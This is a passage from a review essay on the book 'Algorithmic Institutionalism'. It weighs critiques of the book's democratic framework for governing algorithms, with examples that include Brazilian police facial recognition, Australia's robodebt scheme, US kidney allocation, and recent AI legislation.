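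According to Cantarini, the book's chapter on security covers surveillance and risk assessment. Brazilian police cameras, which other researchers have studied, are a good test of the framework. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a database of wanted people and flags likely matches, and officers decide whether to stop someone. The system thus directs the conduct of the police and, through them, the public.

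In *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), Brazil's Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC, a research centre on public security, counted 376 active projects using the technology in the country as of April 2025. These could put nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population, under surveillance.

Neither crime statistics nor population explained the distribution of facial recognition projects, according to Nunes, a researcher quoted in Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. In an earlier count reported in the article, Goiás had 45 projects and São Paulo only 12, although São Paulo has about six times as many inhabitants. Projects differ enormously in size, though, and the city of São Paulo's Smart Sampa scheme alone provided for 20,000 cameras.

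Brasilino and Assunção (2026), in *Reconhecimento facial e militarização da segurança pública no Brasil*, trace facial recognition in Brazil back to the World Cup and the Olympics. The authorities built command centres and installed cameras for these events, and justified them as exceptional measures. That justification later made it easier to treat biometric surveillance as normal policing.

But use of the technology fell after the fiscal crisis of 2015 and grew again from 2019, when Jair Bolsonaro's government allowed states and cities to pay for it from the national public security fund. Companies offered free trials to build a market. Path dependence alone does not explain this revival, which also depended on an election, new money and public fear of crime.

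Patterns of past policing also persist in the data. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* cites a study of 151 arrests made using facial recognition between March and October 2019. In the 42 cases where the researchers knew the suspect's race, 90.5% of suspects were Black. Black people made up 66.7% of Brazil's prisoners that year, so their share of these arrests was high even for an already unequal system.

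It does not show how much of the difference comes from the software. Race was unknown in most cases, and about half the arrests took place in Bahia, where roughly four in five residents are Black or of mixed race. Even if the software recognised every face equally well, the placement of cameras and the choice of names on the list could skew the result.

The results were also poor for the amount of surveillance involved. In a trial that began in Copacabana during the 2019 Carnival, cameras captured nearly three million facial images in the first phase and matched 2,465 of them to the database. The police extended the programme to other areas, and it had led to 63 arrests by October. At a four-day Carnival event in Feira de Santana, in Bahia, the system's efficacy rate was below 4%.

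A consumer group obtained an injunction against a São Paulo subway operator that used cameras to read passengers' emotions for advertising, arguing that nobody had consented. Someone whom public security cameras wrongly identify has more at stake, and may learn of the system only when an officer stops him, but he has fewer legal tools. Brazil's data protection law largely exempts public security and leaves it to a separate law, and the 2024 chapter found no such law in force.

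### What did the framework add?

Other people found nearly all of this without the framework. Journalists obtained Facebook's internal documents, Amnesty investigated Meta, researchers requested records from the police, and experimenters changed people's feeds. In their Fulbrighter Network interview, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida credit "various studies" with showing that algorithms strengthen polarisation and prejudice. They present the institutional argument as their own innovation, but Napoli and others had already made it, and Farrell and Fourcade, a political scientist and a sociologist, called algorithms "major social institutions" in an essay in early 2023.

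Cantarini objects that other researchers had already explained algorithmic bias. Her objection applies particularly to the historical lens, which *Algorithmic Institutionalism* says can uncover how and why biases entered a system. She is right about the discovery of bias. Brasilino and Assunção even reconstruct the history of Brazil's cameras without using the framework.

Her objection is weaker against another use of history, explaining why a problem outlasts its cause. Knowing that a police database is skewed does not explain why cameras bought for a football tournament became permanent. Similarly, finding bias in a feed does not show that its effects may remain after the company switches the algorithm off. A researcher who thought of the feed as an institution would have had reason to expect the effects to last.

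Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida could make more of this advantage. Their six dimensions help researchers describe a system, but don't indicate which dimension matters most or how large an effect to expect. A prediction that removing a ranking rule usually won't restore earlier behaviour would be more useful, because experiments could prove it wrong.

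## What would it mean to democratise algorithms, and would it work?

The epistocratic argument that Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida reject is old, but algorithms now take the place that Plato gave to philosophers:

1. A public decision is legitimate if it has good results.
2. Good results require knowledge.
3. Algorithms have more of the relevant knowledge than people do.
4. Therefore algorithms should decide.

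Premise 3 is true in some fields. A program can compare millions of tax returns and detect a pattern of fraud that no inspector would see. But someone has to choose what such a program predicts. Forecasting spending more accurately would not have made the Optum system better at assessing medical need.

Even perfect predictions would not justify the conclusion. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to decide what he eats. The American philosopher David Estlund raised this kind of objection to rule by human experts. He argued that power over people needs a justification they can understand and could reasonably accept.

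Premise 1 also leaves out much of what democracies require of people in power. A mayor has authorisation because residents elected her under known rules, and accountability because she must explain her decisions and can lose her job over them. According to Mendonça and colleagues, algorithmic systems usually lack both. People trust these systems because they expect good results, even though the systems don't carry the burdens of democratic decision-making.

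The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He argues that algorithmic power needs justified ends, legitimate procedures and people with the authority to use it. A benefits program that always pays the right amount meets the first condition but may still fail the other two.

Almeida divides accountability into the responsibility of the people who run an institution and the institution's ability to respond to citizens. A helpline whose staff apologise for a wrong decision but cannot change it lacks that ability.

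### Danaher's doubts about participation

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, agrees that good results are not enough, but doubts that participation can survive. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, not one in which machines seize power. In an argument modelled on Estlund's, he says that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

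Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The staff know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to govern citizens this way. They must be able to examine the factors behind a decision as well as its general purpose, though they don't need to understand every line of code. Trade secrets, machine learning and the layering of one program on another all make such scrutiny difficult.

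Simply refusing to use such systems would have costs. Understaffed tax offices would catch fewer cheats, and some human prejudice might go uncorrected. Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep people involved, and finds a problem with each:

- **Human review** may be impossible if nobody can interpret the system. If experts can, citizens have to trust the experts, which brings back epistocracy.
- **Enhancing human minds** with drugs or implants might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but probably not the gap between people and machines.
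- **Watching the authorities** with cameras and recorders gives citizens more data, but no better understanding of how a program used theirs.
- **Personal AI assistants** could explain other algorithms. But citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant, and might defer to it without understanding any more.

The last idea has become much more practical since Danaher wrote, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter. A few companies supply most of the chatbots, so his worry about dependence still applies. Danaher thinks combining review and enhancement offers the best hope, but he is not optimistic.

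Danaher's standard of understanding is demanding. Few citizens could explain how their pension is calculated, yet most people don't consider the pension system illegitimate. He replies that existing deference to experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can. A defender of participation could ask only that citizens understand what a system aims at and which considerations count, and that someone independent of its owner can check the rest.

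### The values and what they would require

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida want democracies to build six values into algorithmic systems: participation, equality, pluralism, accountability, public debate and liberty. Almeida pairs accountability with transparency. The authors state these values in general terms, so the requirements below illustrate what the values might mean in practice.

| Value | A social media feed | A benefits system |
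|---|---|---|
| Participation | Users, and outsiders whom the feed affects, have a say in what the ranking rewards | Claimants help to design and test the system before its launch |
| Equality | Moderation works as well in Burmese as in English | Wrongful refusals do not fall mainly on one group |
| Pluralism | Users can choose between several rankings, including some from other developers | The system can handle households and jobs that do not fit the standard form |
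| Accountability | The company publishes its main ranking weights and admits independent auditors | Every refusal comes with a reason, a responsible office and a route of appeal |
| Public debate | The company announces major changes early enough for people to object | The legislature debates the criteria as well as the budget |
| Liberty | Users can turn off personalisation | Claimants can refuse a facial scan without losing their money |

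Australia's "robodebt" scheme failed most of the criteria in the right-hand column. From 2016 the government used an automated system to accuse benefit recipients of owing it money, and many of the debts were wrong. A parliamentary inquiry linked the harm to excluding the people affected from the system's design. The government later conceded that its method of calculating debts had no basis in law, so the scheme lacked authorisation as well as accountability. It settled a class action at a cost of about A$1.2 billion.

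The values can also conflict. A feed that must show users opinions they have chosen to avoid becomes more pluralistic but leaves them somewhat less free. If a tax office publishes exactly what triggers an audit, it becomes more transparent but also easier to cheat. Danaher mentions the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who dismiss the worry about cheating in the case of credit scores for lack of evidence. Mendonça and colleagues can't dismiss it so easily, because gaming is one of their six dimensions.

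### Who would do the governing?

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida distrust concentrated power, whether a state or a company holds it. They think state regulation on its own tends to be rigid, centralised, short of expertise and too general, and that self-regulation by companies is not enough. They propose that governments, companies and civil society oversee algorithms together through a network of different institutions. Because platforms cross borders, participation should too, and it should include ordinary people affected by high-risk systems as well as officials and experts.

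The network would work at Almeida's three levels, from global to algorithmic. He recommends borrowing from environmental governance, where institutions also have to manage a shared problem at several levels. For a news feed, an international body might set standards for researchers' access to data, a national law might give users a right of appeal, and the company might have to publish its ranking weights.

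The proposal does not settle who decides when members of the network disagree. Shared responsibility may also make it easier for each member to blame another. In an article for *The Journal of Politics*, the political philosopher Ugur Aytac offers a more definite plan, in which boards of randomly selected citizens would have the authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms. This would limit the power of companies without handing too much of it to governments.

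Aytac's boards would at least show what authorisation could look like for a feed. But people not selected would have to accept decisions they had no part in. The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises randomly selected assemblies for this reason in *Democracy without Shortcuts*. The boards would need to persuade the wider public, and there would have to be some way of overruling them.

### The transplant algorithm

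Almeida illustrates his approach with an algorithm that gives each patient an allocation score. A computer scientist may ask how accurate the score is and how many decimal places it needs, but Almeida argues that technology experts should not settle the matter alone, because the score determines who lives and who dies. He lists four strategies for governing such a system: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing.

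The example on Almeida's slide is almost certainly the American kidney allocation system, though the slide doesn't name the organ or the country. David Robinson wrote about this system in his book *Voices in the Code*. In an interview, the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he groups the experts' recommendations under the same four headings as the slide and uses the same term, "allocation score". The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the book with a similar warning against leaving experts "holding the moral microphone".

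An early attempt to involve the public in medical decisions failed. In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner made long-term dialysis possible, but he had four machines and far more patients than they could treat. He thought that doctors had no special authority on the ethical question of whom to save, so a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, made the choice. The committee had no clear rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men with families to support. It closed after a public outcry.

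By the 2000s software was ranking patients for donated kidneys, and the transplant network spent about a decade redesigning it. The network first proposed giving each kidney to whoever would gain the most extra years of life. That would have shut out many older patients, even though the rule sounds neutral. Kidney failure is also three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of worse access to care, so Robinson thinks the rule would have punished people for earlier disadvantages. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), one patient objected that healthy habits had made their kidneys last longer, and that the plan would now penalise them for being older.

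The planners dropped the idea after public meetings. Their next proposal matched most kidneys to patients of a similar age, and the government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. The final system took effect in late 2014. In Robinson's account, the youngest and healthiest kidneys go to the youngest and healthiest patients, while everyone on the list still has a chance. Stanford HAI reports instead that waiting time decides who gets the best fifth of kidneys. The transplant network's published policy supports Robinson, since it offers these kidneys first to the patients with the longest expected survival.

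The four strategies supported one another. Published forecasts let patients see how a proposal would affect them. Plain explanations let people without medical training join the debate, although they also gave power to the experts who wrote them. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, audits the results, so the people who run the system don't evaluate their own work.

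The kidney system is good evidence that public participation can change an algorithm's basic aim. It only partly answers Danaher, because it follows explicit priorities that people can read and debate, and a machine-learning system may not. But people choose the goals of machine-learning systems too. Facebook's users could have debated how much weight to give an angry reaction, even if none of them understood how the software predicted anger.

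The transplant system also had advantages that a social media feed lacks. In 1984 Congress declared organs a national resource and ordered that a matching system be created, which gave the system a democratic mandate. A social media company has no such mandate and no duty to hold public meetings. It can also change its ranking in an afternoon, whereas the kidney reform took about ten years.

Even this careful process missed important problems. The debate focused more on fairness among patients already on the list than on how they got there. Hospitals risk closure if too many transplants fail, so they have a reason to turn away patients who lack transport or someone to care for them at home. Stanford HAI adds that few people in the kidney debate noticed the arbitrary boundaries between donation areas. The network redrew its map after a New York woman who needed a lung went to court in 2017.

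### Cantarini's objections to the proposal

Cantarini complains that *Algorithmic Institutionalism* doesn't explain how anyone would monitor or enforce democratic values. She expects companies to put profit first, and wants the law to require them to assess their systems' impact. Mendonça and colleagues also reject reliance on self-regulation, and Almeida's audits would help with monitoring. But an auditor can only report a problem, so someone else must have the power to impose a fine or order a change. In the transplant case, federal law and a lawsuit provided some of that power. Cantarini's objection stands until Mendonça and colleagues say which members of their network would have such powers.

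She also finds no systematic definition of "high risk". "Algorithmic Institutionalism" describes high-risk algorithms as those with significant public consequences for people's lives and fundamental rights. Robinson similarly thinks that the stakes depend on what a decision means to the people it affects, not on the technology. That is sensible but leaves difficult cases open. For example, a dating app's ranking rule could influence who marries whom across a whole city, even though a single bad suggestion does little harm.

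Another objection is that the list of values omits social justice, human dignity and fundamental rights. This is only partly right. In a talk in March 2024, nine months before Cantarini submitted her article, Almeida said that social justice must be an integral part of governance, citing the environmental social scientist Jouni Paavola. Cantarini makes this point against the book in almost the same words, with the same citation. But Almeida's own list of democratic values did not include social justice, and equality covers only part of it.

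The omission of rights matters more, because rights are needed to limit what a majority can authorise. A frightened electorate might authorise police cameras that repeatedly lead officers to stop innocent Black men, and the police might answer to that electorate. The use of the cameras would then meet both tests but still be unjust.

Cantarini's last objection concerns authorisation. Brazilian and European data protection laws already list the legal grounds on which organisations may use personal data, including consent and "legitimate interest". She asks whether the authors mean that algorithms have no legal basis, that the existing bases are inadequate, or that consent is a fiction.

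They could answer that permission to use data is different from permission to govern. A Facebook user may agree to the use of her own data, but she can't consent on behalf of the people her feed turns her against. In 2012 researchers changed the emotional content of many users' feeds to see whether their own posts would change. Even if those users had fully consented, that would not have settled who may decide what a whole society sees. Cantarini has a stronger case for public bodies, however. If parliament passes a law permitting an automated benefits system and setting its criteria, that is surely a form of democratic authorisation. The authors need to distinguish such systems from those that rely on users clicking "agree".

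### Do older institutions have to change first?

The proposal relies on parliaments, courts and regulators that are in trouble themselves. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida acknowledge that elections and party systems are under daily attack, so Cantarini asks whether democratisation in the classical sense can be enough. Fernandes points out that many people believe national institutions serve economic and political elites, and that no global institution has real authority to regulate worldwide processes. Fernandes concludes that democratising algorithms requires fully democratising the old national institutions and creating new global ones.

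In a related argument about the United States, *To Democratize Algorithms*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, contends that participation will not remedy the harm algorithms do to oppressed groups unless those groups gain more power in existing institutions. Without that power, the people with the most to lose may take part without changing anything.

The kidney case suggests that reform can begin before democracy is perfect. It also shows a problem with doing so, since people who are not on the waiting list cannot vote for a fairer ranking. Mendonça and colleagues treat democratisation as a horizon that guides practice and criticism, which allows for gradual improvement. But Fernandes is right that the global layer of their account is the least developed, since people in Myanmar, for example, have no vote in the United States, where Meta sets Facebook's rules.

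### The two tests and current law

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida have not applied authorisation and accountability to the laws below, but the exercise helps to show what the tests require.

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, comes closest to the systems in the book. The anthropologist Isabela Kalil, in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* (2026), calls it the country's most established attempt at a general AI law, and studies the disputes over its treatment of risk, rights, governance and public participation. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would let people affected by high-risk systems demand an explanation and human review, which would improve accountability. It also lists high-risk uses, as Cantarini would want, but senators removed social media ranking from the list before the vote.

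The president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, then postponed the vote on the bill while he sought an agreement with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. This is a modest form of accountability. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The act gives neither the public nor anyone acting for it a say in whether a company may release a model at all.

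The proposed federal MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, as Transformer (December 2026) explained in "The strongest AI bills yet". Whether this counts as authorisation in the sense used in "Algorithmic Institutionalism" depends on where the regulator gets its power. If an elected Congress creates the regulator, sets its criteria and can overrule it, approval is at least indirect authorisation by American voters. If the regulator's experts answer to nobody, it looks more like epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

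Approval by even a well-governed regulator would not authorise every use of an AI model. When a drug agency approves a medicine, it permits a company to sell the drug, not to decide who must take it. Likewise, approving an AI model would not entitle a welfare office to use it to cut someone's benefits, or a platform to use it to rank the news. Those uses would need separate authorisation. People in other countries would also have had no part in the original approval.
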